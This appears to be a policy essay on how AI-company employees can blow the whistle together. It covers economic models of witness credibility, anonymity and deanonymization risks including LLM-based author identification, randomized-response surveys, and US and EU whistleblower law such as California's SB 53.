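Pei and Strulovici (2020), in *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility*, consider an offender who adjusts his behaviour to the rule, unlike the offenders in Lee and Suen's main model. A manager has two opportunities to commit an offence, each with a different witness. The witnesses decide at the same time whether to accuse him. They want him punished if they saw an offence, but they may also like or dislike him for unrelated reasons. If they accuse him and he escapes punishment, they suffer retaliation. A judge, who could also be an employer, punishes him if it seems likely enough that he committed at least one offence. The punishment is severe compared with his gain from offending.

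Pei and Strulovici show that the judge will then punish him only if both witnesses accuse him. If one accusation could be enough, two would make punishment certain, and he would never risk an offence. But if he never offended, the judge would have no reason to believe any accusation, so he could offend safely. In the only stable outcome, a single accusation never leads to punishment and two sometimes do.

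The manager responds by committing at most one offence, because a second offence would create the second accuser. Suppose there is a 30% chance that he offends in front of Ruth, a 30% chance that he offends in front of Omar, and a 40% chance that he does neither. If Ruth sees an offence, she knows that Omar saw nothing and will probably stay silent, so she risks facing retaliation alone if she reports it. If she sees nothing, there is a 43% chance that Omar saw an offence. Omar is therefore more likely to make an accusation alongside hers if hers is false than if it is true.

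Honest witnesses hold back as a result, and people with a grudge are more willing to lie. As the punishment becomes more severe, someone who saw nothing becomes almost as likely to make an accusation as someone who saw an offence. If each report were only 1.1 times as likely when an allegation was true, instead of four times, two reports would raise a 10% probability that it was true to just 12%. More witnesses make this worse. Each is more likely to accuse the manager, rather than leave it to others, but the extra accusations are less informative.

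One solution is to judge each allegation separately. The manager then gains nothing by limiting himself to one offence, each witness can decide without guessing what the other saw, and their reports remain informative. But this can produce results that seem unfair. If the judge must be more than 50% sure to punish, a manager who almost certainly abused one of two employees would go free if the chance was 49.5% for each. Another manager with a 51% chance of having abused a single employee would be punished.

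In the 2021 revision of their paper, Pei and Strulovici find that requiring reports from both accusers is still sometimes the best rule. This rule prevents a second offence, which can make up for less informative reports if false accusations are common or if the authorities will tolerate very few wrongful punishments. Judging each report separately works better when few people would lie and the authorities can accept more mistakes.

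Sealing reports until both witnesses have accused the manager doesn't solve the problem. It protects a lone accuser from retaliation, but as Pei and Strulovici point out, it also lets people lie with impunity. If there were no retaliation and people had the preferences in one of their numerical examples, 84% of those who saw an offence would accuse the manager, but so would 50% of those who saw nothing. Someone who saw an offence would be only 1.7 times as likely to make an accusation as someone who didn't. If there is any chance of a leak, witnesses still risk retaliation, and the original problem returns.

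A service can reduce the number of lies by checking accounts before it releases them, but neither model includes such checks. Pei and Strulovici's model also requires each offence to have its own witness, as harassment often does. It fits less well when five engineers see the same skipped test, because each knows that the others saw it too, so an honest witness has more reason to expect support than a liar does.

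Managers could change this by letting only one person see each part of a problem. If they knew a regulator would ignore any report from a single source, they would have a reason to restrict information further, and Ruth would be right to expect that nobody could back her up. A regulator can weaken that incentive by being willing to investigate one detailed, well-documented account.

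## How well does a group hide its members?

When a manager lets only one person see each part of a problem, disclosures also become easier to trace. The anonymity set is everyone who could be the source, given what the employer knows. A whistleblower is safer in a set of 500 than in a set of two.

A single phrase in an anonymous report can reduce the number of people who could have written it. *Silencing the Risk, Not the Whistle* (Staufer, Pallas and Berendt, 2024) describes a hypothetical company where a manager pours a toxin into a sink. If the report says this happened "after our group meeting", the author must be one of the five people in that group. If only one of them stayed behind, the company knows who wrote it. A report that somebody poured a liquid somewhere in the building would protect its author, but it would be too vague to investigate.

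### Identification by elimination

Suppose a newspaper publishes a line from an AI company's internal document and a remark from one of its meetings. The company's records show that twelve people opened the document and five attended the meeting, but only two did both. If a single person supplied the line and the remark, it was one of those two.

The US government found Reality Winner, an intelligence contractor, in much the same way. In 2017 a news outlet that was preparing a story gave an intelligence agency a copy of a classified report. *Affidavit in Support of Application for Arrest Warrant* (Garrick, 2017) describes what followed. Creases in the pages suggested that someone had printed the report and carried it out by hand. Six people had printed it, and only Winner's desk computer showed any email contact with the outlet. Four days after the outlet first contacted the agency, she admitted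 to the FBI that she had sent the report. She had sent it by post, but her email contact with the outlet singled her out from the other five.

OpenAI has reportedly automated this kind of search. Its security team pastes a news article into a version of ChatGPT that can read internal documents and employees' Slack messages and emails, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*, which cites The Information. The system looks for files and channels that contain the published facts and shows who had access to them. It is unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way.

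### When the facts come from different people

Now suppose that Ruth supplied the document and Omar the remark. Ruth wasn't at the meeting and Omar never opened the document, so an employer looking for one source would rule them both out and suspect two innocent colleagues. This scenario is the best support for the claim, which Jones repeats, that matching whistleblowers "better protects individuals' identities".

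The protection weakens once the employer considers that there may be two sources. The table assumes that everyone who had access to a fact is equally likely to have disclosed it.

| Chance the employer gives to each person being a source | If it assumes one source | If it assumes two | If it thinks both equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the two who did both | 50% | 26% | 38% |
| Omar, who only attended the meeting | 0% | 21% | 10% |
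| Ruth, who only read the document | 0% | 9% | 4% |

Even an employer that is sure there were two sources suspects the innocent pair most. This helps Ruth and Omar, but their colleagues could lose their jobs over something they didn't do. A group should consider that risk before it publishes.

Omar is also in more danger than Ruth, because each fact has its own anonymity set. Twelve people could have supplied the document, but only five could have supplied the remark, however many people join the group. If Omar had been alone with his manager when he heard the remark, joining a group would not hide him. A lawyer preparing a joint disclosure should therefore ask how many people knew each fact, and leave out or blur any that only one or two knew.

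Members are harder to hide when two of them confirm the same fact, because everyone who knew it comes under more suspicion. If Ruth had also been at the meeting, and the newspaper attributed the remark to two people who were there, each of the five would have a 40% chance of being a source instead of 20%. Two members who supply different facts can make the search for sources harder.

### One mistake can expose the rest

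Each extra member is also another person who could make a mistake. If Ruth, Omar and Lena each have an independent 5% chance of exposure, the chance that the employer identifies at least one of them is 1 − 0.95³, or 14%. With ten members it is 40%.

Ruth's risk in the group depends on whether the first person exposed leads the employer to the others. If that always happens, joining the group raises her risk from 5% to 14%. If it happens half the time, her risk is about 10%. In the worst case, she is less likely to be found in the group than alone only if pooling facts cuts each member's own risk from 5% to below 1.7%. Pooling might do that if the employer searches for a single source, but probably not if the employer knows from the start that it is looking for a group.

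Contact between members can lead an employer from one to another. An employer that suspects Ruth can check whether she recently began messaging someone she had no reason to work with. According to TIME, new technology has made it easier for companies to install monitoring software on employees' phones and computers and to use AI to look for unusual behaviour. Members can avoid work devices, but two colleagues who suddenly start having lunch together may still attract attention.

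By default, Psst keeps matched people apart, which limits this danger because Ruth can't name Omar if she doesn't know who he is. But it also means they can't talk to each other. Gibson told TIME that members of a group have "a handful of people you can reach out to and talk to", which matters to someone whose former colleagues have stopped talking to them.

### Small teams and writing style

Anonymity within a small team offers little protection. If a disclosure clearly came from a team of five, the employer can question all five, move them to other work or cut off their access, even if it doesn't know which one was responsible. A group drawn from several teams is harder to punish in this way.

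The records also show who complained. More than 95% of whistleblowers first try to solve the problem internally, according to the Society of Professional Journalists' *The Whistleblower Project*, so "their fingerprints are already on the information" when they go outside the organization. If twelve people read a document but only Ruth objected to it, the employer will investigate her first. If someone in the group never complained, it would be safer for that person to supply the document.

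Writing style can identify someone even when many people knew the facts. In the toxin example, Staufer and colleagues note that a misspelling such as "recepticle" may be typical of one employee, and that putting the date before the place may suggest a native speaker of German or Dutch. They built a tool that removes risky details and then has a language model rewrite the text. In a test on film reviews by 62 people, the tool reduced the share of reviews that software attributed to the right author from 98.81% to 31.22%. That is a large improvement, but random guessing would be right only 1.6% of the time.

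Language models have since made identification much cheaper. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Lermen, Swanson and colleagues took 338 users of the forum Hacker News whose real identities were public, and summarised their posts without names or links. Using details such as careers and interests, an AI agent with web search correctly identified 67% of them for $1 to $4 each, and 90% of the names it gave were right. These users had not tried to hide, so most people who want to stay anonymous would be harder to identify. But an employer usually has a much easier task than searching the whole internet, since it may only have to choose among the twelve people who opened a document.

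Writing style alone is sometimes enough to identify an author. In *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, the journalist Kelsey Piper describes how Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 recognised her as the author of text she had never published. The model couldn't identify people who had published nothing under their real names, according to Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026). This won't reassure many employees, because their employers have years of their emails to compare with an anonymous statement.

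A lawyer can hide the members' styles by writing one summary for the public and keeping the original statements for investigators.

### An informer in the group

An employer's agent who plants a report in an escrow may learn only that another report exists, but one who joins the group can learn who its members are, what evidence they have and when they plan to disclose it. Employment checks won't keep out an agent who is an actual employee.

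A sincere member may also become an informer out of fear, or give names in return for a promotion. Suppose each colleague Ruth approaches has a 2% chance of telling management. The chance that at least one has told is 18% after ten approaches and 64% after 50. Approaching people one at a time doesn't change these odds, but it may let her stop before management knows about everyone.

Asking each newcomer for evidence helps a little to keep out an employer's agent, because the employer won't want to hand over anything really damaging. But the agent could supply a forged document, which would discredit the group if it published it. The employer could also give suspected members slightly different versions of a memo and see which version appears in the press.

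Members are safest when each deals only with the lawyer, who checks the evidence and keeps the combined file. An agent would then learn little beyond what the lawyer's questions revealed. But Ruth and Omar couldn't compare notes to work out what they were missing, and the lawyer may not know enough about AI safety tests to do it for them.

### How the response can identify the source

Even if nobody leaks a name, what happens after a report can show that somebody made one. *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2019) models this problem with a head office, a manager who may be misbehaving, and a worker who knows whether the manager is. Head office relies on the worker's reports to decide when to intervene, and the manager can threaten to retaliate against the worker if it does.

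Suppose head office investigates whenever the worker reports the manager and never otherwise. The manager tells the worker, "If anyone investigates me, you'll lose your job." An investigation would prove that the worker had talked, so the manager would know when to retaliate. If the threat works, the worker stays silent, no investigation follows and the manager never has to retaliate.

Now suppose head office investigates after 70% of reports, and also 20% of the time when there has been no report. An investigation no longer proves that the worker talked. If the manager still punishes the worker after every investigation, he will punish a silent worker one time in five, and he could lose a good employee and attract attention. If he punishes the worker after only some investigations, the worker has less to fear.

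Chassang and Padró i Miquel conclude that if a head office's response depends too closely on the reports it receives, employees will stop reporting. To protect the people who report, the head office has to respond in a way that reveals little about whether anyone reported. As a result, it investigates some innocent managers and ignores some genuine reports, which is hard to accept if a report describes an immediate danger.

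If a regulator inspects a company only when two reports match, the company can infer from an inspection that at least two employees have reported it. If the regulator also inspects companies at random, the company can be less sure of this. The regulator can also hide the reason for a visit by asking for a broad set of documents, including many that no whistleblower mentioned.

### Adding noise to the answers

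Chassang later helped to test the idea on garment workers in Bangladesh. In *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (2023), Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues surveyed 2,245 workers by phone at two plants of a large manufacturer. They excluded 102 workers, mainly because one interviewer hadn't followed the procedure, and analysed answers from the other 2,143, who worked in 112 production teams. The survey asked workers whether their line supervisor had threatened them, or harassed them physically or sexually, in the past year.

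The researchers randomly assigned about half of the workers to answer directly. For the rest, the system kept every "yes" and changed one in five "no" answers to "yes". The interviewer explained this before asking the questions. If a "yes" leaked, the worker could plausibly say that the system had changed it from a "no".

Suppose 100 workers take part and 10 of them say yes. The system also records 18 of the other 90 as yes, for a total of 28. Anyone who sees one of these recorded answers can be only 36% sure that the worker really said yes. The researchers can still estimate how many did, because they know how much noise they added:

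(28% − 20%) / (100% − 20%) = 10%

In an older method, respondents roll a die in private and say yes regardless of the truth if it lands on certain numbers. Frightened people often ignore the die and say no, which leaves fewer false yeses to hide the true ones. Boudreau and colleagues avoided this by having the system randomly record some no answers as yes.

| Type of harassment | Workers reporting it when asked directly | Increase with noise | Relative increase |
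|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | 9.9% | 4.5 percentage points | 45% |
| Physical harassment | 1.5% | 4.4 points | 290% |
| Sexual harassment | 1.8% | 4.8 points | 271% |

The relative increases look large partly because few workers reported physical or sexual harassment when asked directly. Even so, about three in four workers who would report physical harassment with the noise kept quiet without it. Nobody could check the answers, so some of the extra reports may have been false. But workers seem to have understood the protection. About 91% correctly answered both questions about how it worked, and the increases remained when the researchers counted everyone else's answers as no. The noise also did not change answers to a later question about leave requests, which everyone answered directly.

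The experiment also tested two other ways to reassure workers. Some interviewers didn't ask workers to name their team or supervisor, and some chatted about family and hobbies first. Neither approach had a clear effect on its own, although the estimates were imprecise. Being able to deny an answer seems to have mattered more to these workers than leaving out their team.

Among teams where at least one worker reported sexual harassment, only about 8% had a second worker who did. The figure was 14% for physical harassment and 17% for threats. An escrow that waited for two victims of the same supervisor would have kept most of these reports sealed. The true figures are probably higher, because the estimates drew on an average of only seven workers per team and some victims may have stayed silent even with the noise.

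An AI company could use a noisy survey to estimate how many employees had seen someone skip a required safety test. A regulator couldn't learn from the survey which test was skipped, and no one could fairly punish a manager based on one answer that the system might have changed. Noisy surveys also work badly in very small teams. If everyone knows that the system adds at most one yes to a team of five, two recorded yeses prove that somebody complained.

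### Three kinds of protection

A whistleblower in a group can hide their name from everyone, give it only to a lawyer, or publish it alongside many others.

| Protection | How it can fail | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Name hidden from everyone | The facts, writing style or computer records identify the author | Reporting without trusting anyone with a name |
| Name known only to a lawyer | The same clues identify the author, or someone obtains the name from the lawyer | Private advice and a disclosure planned around each member's risk |
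| Public name among many | The employer punishes some or all of the people named | Open support and direct answers to questions |

Hiding a name from everyone, including the recipient, works best when many people know the facts in the report. It helps little if only two people could have written the report, and the recipient may have no way to warn the author of that risk.

Most small groups are better off using a lawyer. Only someone who knows where each member works can see that a member's remark came from a meeting of only five people, which could identify that member, and suggest leaving it out. The group then depends on the lawyer's security and on legal privilege.

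People who publish their names rely on the employer finding it too expensive or embarrassing to punish them all, rather than on an anonymity set. If a company dismissed four of 200 signatories, the average risk would be 2%, but the organisers' risk would probably be much higher. Large numbers don't always deter a large employer. Jones reported in August 2025 that Meta had recently fired about 20 employees for sharing internal information with journalists. Some open letters reduce the danger by also accepting anonymous signatures from people who have proved where they work.

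A group's former employees, who have no job left to lose, can speak publicly while its current employees give their evidence to a lawyer. The public members can then answer questions without drawing attention to the others, as long as they disclose only what they could have known themselves. If the public members left the company in March and the group publishes an email from May, the company will know that somebody inside is helping them.

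## How does the law treat people who report together?

US law has no general category for group whistleblowers. If three people sign one report, a court decides separately for each person whether the law covers them, that kind of problem and that recipient. One signatory can therefore have strong protection while another has none. Labour law is the main exception, because it protects employees for acting together.

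### Acting together under labour law

Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act gives most private-sector employees the right to act together for "mutual aid or protection", whether or not they have a union. An employer breaks the law by dismissing someone for doing so. The employee has six months to file a charge with the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which can order the employer to reinstate them and pay lost wages.

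Two people who object together to their hours are plainly acting in concert. One person can be too, if she is trying to start group action or passing on a complaint that colleagues share. In 2019 the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) made it harder to show that one person was acting in concert by adopting a five-factor checklist. In August 2023, in a case involving Miller Plastic Products, it went back to weighing all the evidence, as the NLRB's *Board Returns to Totality of Circumstances Test for Determining Concerted Activity* explains. A federal appeals court upheld that approach in June 2025. According to the lawyers Ambrozaitis and Devlin, the court also found that the Board had overlooked evidence that the company might have dismissed the employee anyway.

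The broader test can help employees who have not yet formed a group. If Ruth asks Omar whether he also objects to something about their work, hoping they will do something about it, her question may already count as concerted activity. An unsigned message can count too. The NLRB (2026) reports that in June 2026 the Board ruled against a Texas dental practice that had dismissed an employee, and accepted that an anonymous email in the case was concerted activity.

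The test still stood in September 2026, but it may not last. Republicans have held a 3–1 majority on the Board since August, and by custom three votes are enough to overturn a precedent, according to Brightmine's *Additional NLRB Member Opens Door to Reverse Union-Friendly Decisions* (2026). On 23 September the new majority overturned another 2023 decision, which had limited how employers could discipline people for misconduct during concerted activity (Littler, *NLRB Returns to Mixed-Motive Standard for Punishment of Employee Misconduct*). The company can now discipline Omar for insulting a manager during a joint protest if it would have punished the same insult in any other setting, but Ruth keeps her own protection.

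The activity must also be for "mutual aid or protection", which is the bigger obstacle for whistleblowers. OnLabor's *Miller Plastic Explores Concertedness* treats this as a separate requirement. In *Eastex* (1978), the Supreme Court let employees campaign on issues beyond their own workplace, but said that some activity could be too weakly linked to their interests as employees to be protected. A complaint about danger to the public may fail for this reason. In 2004 the Board refused to protect nursing-home employees who had called a state hotline about excessive heat, because their concern was for the patients rather than their own working conditions.

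Engineers who warn that a model could help someone build a weapon are in a similar position, however many of them sign. They have a stronger claim to protection if they also object to something that affects them as employees, such as pressure to approve tests they haven't finished, or punishment of colleagues who raise concerns. They need to make that connection in the complaint itself. In 1953 the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of television technicians who had attacked the quality of their station's programmes without mentioning their labour dispute. In a later decision, the Board extended protection to some advocacy for people who aren't employees, as Fisher Phillips' *What Employers Should Expect from the NLRB in 2026* (2026) notes. That decision depended on how the advocacy could help the employees themselves.

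Section 7 also leaves out independent contractors and supervisors. A supervisor is anyone who uses independent judgment to hire, dismiss, discipline, assign or direct other employees, whatever their job title. A company can usually dismiss a supervisor for joining a protest that its other staff have a right to hold. It can't dismiss one for refusing to break labour law by, for example, spying on that protest. A group that relies on section 7 should therefore find out early which of its members are supervisors.

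### Sharing a reward

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, expressly allows people to report "jointly with others". If their information leads to more than $1 million in penalties, the SEC pays out a total of between 10% and 30% of what it collects. If it collects $20 million, it will pay out between $2 million and $6 million, whether one person reported or five. Joint applicants usually get equal shares unless they ask for a different split. The SEC sets a separate percentage for each person who reported alone.

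A reward changes the calculation Ruth and Omar faced when deciding whether to report. Suppose the total award would be $4 million, split equally, and the chance of action is 20% with one reporter and 70% with two, as before. Ruth's expected award is $800,000 if she reports alone and $1.4 million if she reports with Omar. If five people report and the chance rises to 90%, each person's expected award is only $720,000. A reward therefore encourages small groups, even though employees who fear retaliation have a reason to report in large ones.

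The law also encourages people to report quickly. The SEC pays for information that it didn't already have or that adds significantly to an investigation, and it can reduce an award if the whistleblower delayed unreasonably. Someone who reports inside the company first can have the SEC use the date of that report if they go to the SEC within 120 days. A sealed deposit with an intermediary is not a report to the company, so it doesn't secure an earlier date.

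Whistleblowers can stay anonymous if they file through a lawyer, who checks who they are and keeps a signed copy of the form, but the SEC must learn their names before it pays them. Each member should join the filing, because the Supreme Court decided in 2018 that the Dodd-Frank Act, which created the programme, protects only people who have reported to the SEC themselves. If Ruth files alone and the company dismisses both her and Omar, the Act doesn't protect him.

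All this applies only to breaches of securities law. Skipping a safety test isn't one, though lying to investors about the test could be.

The False Claims Act covers fraud against the federal government, such as selling an agency an AI system with invented test results. A private person can sue on the government's behalf and keep 15% to 30% of what the government recovers. But once somebody has sued, only the government can bring a related case on the same facts. If Ruth's report is still in escrow when Omar sues, she loses her chance of a share. She may not know he has sued, because these cases start under seal for at least 60 days and often much longer.

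If Ruth and Omar sue together in one complaint, neither blocks the other's claim. The Act's retaliation rule is also unusually good for groups. It protects employees, contractors and agents from punishment for what "associated others" lawfully did to stop the fraud, so Omar may have a claim if the company punishes him for Ruth's lawsuit. A matching service that suspects fraud against the government should agree with each depositor on a date when the lawyer will stop waiting for a match and file.

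### What confidentiality agreements can bar

A non-disclosure agreement bars people from passing on a company's confidential information. A non-disparagement agreement bars them from criticising the company, even if everything they say is true and already public. Employers can use both to keep people from talking to journalists, but usually can't use them to stop a report to the authorities. For example, an SEC rule forbids anyone to hinder a person from contacting SEC staff, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* describes how whistleblowers relied on securities law when they complained to the SEC in 2024 about OpenAI's agreements.

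Labour law limits what employers can ask of departing employees. According to Taft's *A New NLRB Majority*, the NLRB's 2023 *McLaren Macomb* decision treated even routine confidentiality and non-disparagement terms in severance agreements as an unlawful restraint on employees' right to discuss working conditions. This protection may also soon shrink, because in August 2026 the Board's General Counsel asked it to overrule the decision, the law firm Benesch reports.

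People who report together have to worry about what a confidentiality agreement lets them tell each other, as well as what it lets them tell outsiders. An agreement may allow Ruth to discuss a test result only with colleagues who need it for their work, which could rule out Omar in another department. A former employee is an outsider, even if she ran the same test last year. Ruth can usually say that she is worried about how the company treats people who raise concerns, but sending Omar the result is much riskier.

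Ruth and Omar are each safer taking confidential material to a lawyer. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects people from liability under trade-secret law when they disclose a secret in confidence to a lawyer or a government official solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity covers contractors as well as employees. It doesn't cover Ruth's message to Omar, and it may not cover the lawyer telling Omar what Ruth said. A lawyer comparing their accounts should therefore avoid showing either of them the other's documents.

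Because this Act's immunity is limited to reports about a "violation of law", an employee who believes a practice is dangerous but legal gets no immunity from it, even when she talks only to a lawyer. The Act also doesn't clearly prevent the company from suing over a broken contract or over how someone obtained the documents. Asking a lawyer for advice is still much less risky than going to anyone else, and an employee can often describe her problem without revealing a secret.

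### One lawyer, several clients

Legal privilege still applies when several clients share a lawyer. An employer or other outsider generally can't force Ruth, Omar or their lawyer to reveal what they said in confidence to get legal advice. But the two usually can't use the privilege against each other. If they later go to court over how to split an award, each can normally use what the other told the lawyer.

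Privilege doesn't usually cover what members say to each other when no lawyer is involved. If Ruth and Omar plan their disclosure in a private chat, the company may be able to obtain the messages in a lawsuit. Privilege also protects only the conversations with a lawyer and not the facts discussed in them, and a company memo doesn't become privileged when Ruth gives her lawyer a copy.

Members who each have their own lawyer can sometimes share information under a common-interest agreement, which keeps it privileged. Courts disagree about when this works. In New York, a lawsuit must be under way or the parties must reasonably expect one, so a group that only plans to write to a regulator might not qualify.

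Under most US states' rules of professional conduct, a lawyer may represent people whose interests conflict only if the lawyer can serve them all well and each gives informed consent in writing. Conflicts are common in groups. Ruth may want to go to the press while Omar wants to keep his job. Omar may have approved the decision that Ruth is reporting. The company may offer to settle with one of them in return for silence. If a lawyer negotiates one settlement for several clients, each must agree in writing after learning what the others will get.

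A serious conflict can force the lawyer to drop everyone, leaving the members to find new lawyers when they most need advice. It is better to ask at the start who took part in the conduct and to find a separate lawyer for anyone who did.

Psst keeps matched people's identities from each other, which makes this harder. A lawyer normally has to tell each client anything important to that client's case. Suppose the lawyer knows that Ruth's anonymous partner, Omar, is the manager who cancelled her test. Ruth would want to know, but Omar may have spoken only because the lawyer promised to hide his name. Both clients need to agree beforehand on what the lawyer will hold back, and the lawyer may have to refuse to represent one of them.

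### California's law for frontier AI companies

California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects employees in every industry who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of law, whether to the government or inside the company. It doesn't cover reports of dangers that are legal. SB 53, a 2025 California law, protects some of these reports when they come from employees of companies that have trained an AI model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

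SB 53 gives extra protection only to a "covered employee", someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". A covered employee can report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. The risk must be that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

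The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* says courts could read "covered employee" to mean most people who work on security, or only a few members of a safety team. A group drawn from several departments would have the most complete evidence, but it is also the most likely to include people outside the definition. Those employees are still protected when they report violations of SB 53 itself, such as a false statement about catastrophic risk. Contractors can't rely on either protection. An earlier draft included them, but legislators removed them, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly.

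SB 53 also protects a covered employee's disclosures only if they go to certain recipients: the state Attorney General, federal authorities, anyone with authority over the employee, and other covered employees who have authority to investigate or fix the problem. Journalists and ordinary colleagues aren't on the list. The law therefore protects a group's report better than the conversations employees have while forming the group. For example, Ruth's conversation with Omar about the danger is protected if he is her manager, but not if they have the same rank and he has no power to investigate or fix it.

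Large developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also give covered employees an anonymous internal channel. They must send monthly updates to each person who uses it and share the reports with their directors and officers every quarter, leaving out any director or officer accused in the report. If Ruth and Omar each use the channel, the directors should see two reports of the same danger, but neither employee will learn about the other. From January 2027, the Attorney General must publish an anonymised annual summary of covered employees' reports. The summary could give a hesitant employee some evidence that others are reporting too.

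If the company retaliates, the employee only has to show that the report contributed to the retaliation. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same without the report. When deciding whether to block the retaliation during the case, a judge must consider the "chilling effect on other covered employees". Few other parts of the law treat one whistleblower's dismissal as harm to others who might speak up.

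Members who stayed anonymous may find it harder to win such a case. Ruth normally has to show that the company knew or suspected she had made the report in order to show that it contributed to her dismissal. If the company says it didn't know who wrote the report, that may be true. A sealed, dated copy kept with her lawyer would prove that she reported, but not that the company knew.

The penalties for retaliation are small for companies of this size. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the state can fine an employer up to $10,000 for retaliation, compared with up to $1 million for other violations of SB 53. A lawsuit by the employee would probably cost the company more, and lawsuits by several employees more still. In January 2026 the Institute knew of only two companies that had publicly crossed the computing threshold, OpenAI and xAI.

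### New York, Illinois and the federal bill

Most states protect private-sector employees only when they report a violation of law. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch name New York as the exception in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (2026). New York's general Labor Law protects people who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if fewer than 50 people are at risk, and it covers many individual contractors. Workers usually have to make a good-faith effort to tell the employer before going to a public body, unless the danger is imminent or they have another good reason not to.

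Illinois is a second exception. Its general whistleblower law, cited in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025), protects an employee who believes in good faith that an activity poses such a danger. Two members of the same group may therefore have different rights because one works in San Francisco and the other in New York or Chicago.

A proposed federal law could remove some of these differences. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced in May 2025, would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report violations of federal law, security flaws that might let someone steal advanced AI, or a company's failure "to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger. They could report to supervisors, regulators, law enforcement agencies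 or members of Congress. Anyone who proved retaliation would get their job back with double back pay, and no contract could remove these rights.

The bill protects someone who provides information or assists an official investigation, but it doesn't explicitly protect someone who helps a colleague make a disclosure. This gap matters especially to groups. If Omar explains a technical document to Ruth and she alone writes to Congress, the company might be able to punish him. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, recommend copying the protection that federal employees already have.

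Gitau and colleagues also want to delete the bill's words about failing to respond appropriately. As the bill is drafted, a whistleblower might have to prove both that a danger existed and that the company handled it badly, and the company could cite almost any response as a defence. They would extend the bill to some public disclosures and to outside evaluators, who test models without working for the developer. They also want it to explicitly cover lost shares, and to cover threats to a person's visa, because otherwise an employer could pressure the one member of a group whose right to stay in the country depends on the job.

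Sayidali and colleagues report that Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly the same text in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill, and that it was still waiting for a vote in August. A separate bipartisan draft would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law overrides it, so a carelessly written version of the draft could remove California's protections before a federal replacement is ready. General state whistleblowing laws would probably be safer, since they aren't about AI.

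### The European Union

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 deals with groups more directly. It covers employees, managers, contractors, shareholders, volunteers and job applicants. It also protects "facilitators", who confidentially help someone report in a work-related setting, as well as colleagues and relatives who could suffer retaliation at work because of their connection to the whistleblower. If Omar only helps Ruth organize her evidence, or just shares an office with her, the company still can't lawfully punish him for her report.

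Since August 2026, the Directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. In November 2025, the EU opened a secure online tool for reporting these breaches, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*. The Directive covers conduct that defeats the purpose of the rules as well as conduct that breaks them. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general models to assess and reduce serious risks, so cutting a safety test short could be a breach in Europe even though it would be legal in most of the United States.

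The Directive also protects some people who go to the press. They must usually have reported to an authority first and received no proper response within three months, or six in some cases. They can go public immediately if they reasonably believe there is an imminent danger to the public, or that the authority would fail to act or expose them to retaliation. Anonymous whistleblowers keep their protection if someone later identifies them, which helps members of a group when one person's mistake exposes the rest. The details vary because each country implements the Directive through its own law. An engineer in a company's Dublin office could rely on these protections, but they offer little to a colleague in California.

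### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their staff

A company policy can't take away statutory rights, but employees often read the policy first. OpenAI (2026) confirms in its revised policy that staff can report to government agencies, including the NLRB, the SEC and California's Attorney General, and offers an anonymous phone line. It still forbids current and former employees to reveal trade secrets, except in disclosures that the law protects. Employees who send confidential test results to a newspaper therefore break the policy whether they act alone or in a group of twenty.

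OpenAI's compliance, legal, employee relations and security teams handle reports of possible violations. Transformer objects that the legal team would also have to defend the company against the person who reported. If Ruth and Omar both report internally, the legal team could learn that they share a concern before either of them does.

Transformer reported that in December 2025 Anthropic was about to publish its own whistleblowing policy, but AIWI's *AI Companies*, a tracker of such policies, still lists only OpenAI's as public. In its October 2024 *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which set out how it would manage dangerous models, Anthropic promised not to impose non-disparagement terms that could discourage staff from publicly raising safety concerns. This promise leaves more room for public criticism than OpenAI's announcement, which lists agencies but not journalists, though it doesn't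 permit anyone to publish trade secrets.

OpenAI's announcement and Anthropic's promise don't specify how much confidential detail an employee can share with a worried colleague on another team. Both companies should publish an answer, because an employee can't safely ask. One insider told AIWI that it "feels uncomfortable to inquire" about their company's procedures. An employee can read a published policy without alerting a manager that she is thinking of using it.

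### Three people report a lawful danger

Suppose an AI company in California, large enough for SB 53 to apply, used to spend six weeks testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon and now spends three days. Neither the law nor the company's published safety framework sets a minimum, and the company describes the tests truthfully. Ruth is an employee who runs the tests. Omar manages the product launch and can hire and dismiss people. Lena is a self-employed biologist who helps design the tests under a contract. All three sign a letter to the state Attorney General. The company dismisses Ruth and Omar and ends Lena's contract.

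| Law | Ruth, employee | Omar, manager | Lena, contractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 7 of the labour act | Doubtful, because the danger is to the public | No | No |
| California's general law | Only if she reasonably believed the company broke a law | The same | No |
| SB 53 | Yes, if she reasonably believed the risk was catastrophic | Only if his job includes managing such risks | No |
| New York's general law, if they worked there | Yes | Yes | Probably |
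| The proposed federal act | Yes, if the company failed to respond appropriately | The same | The same |

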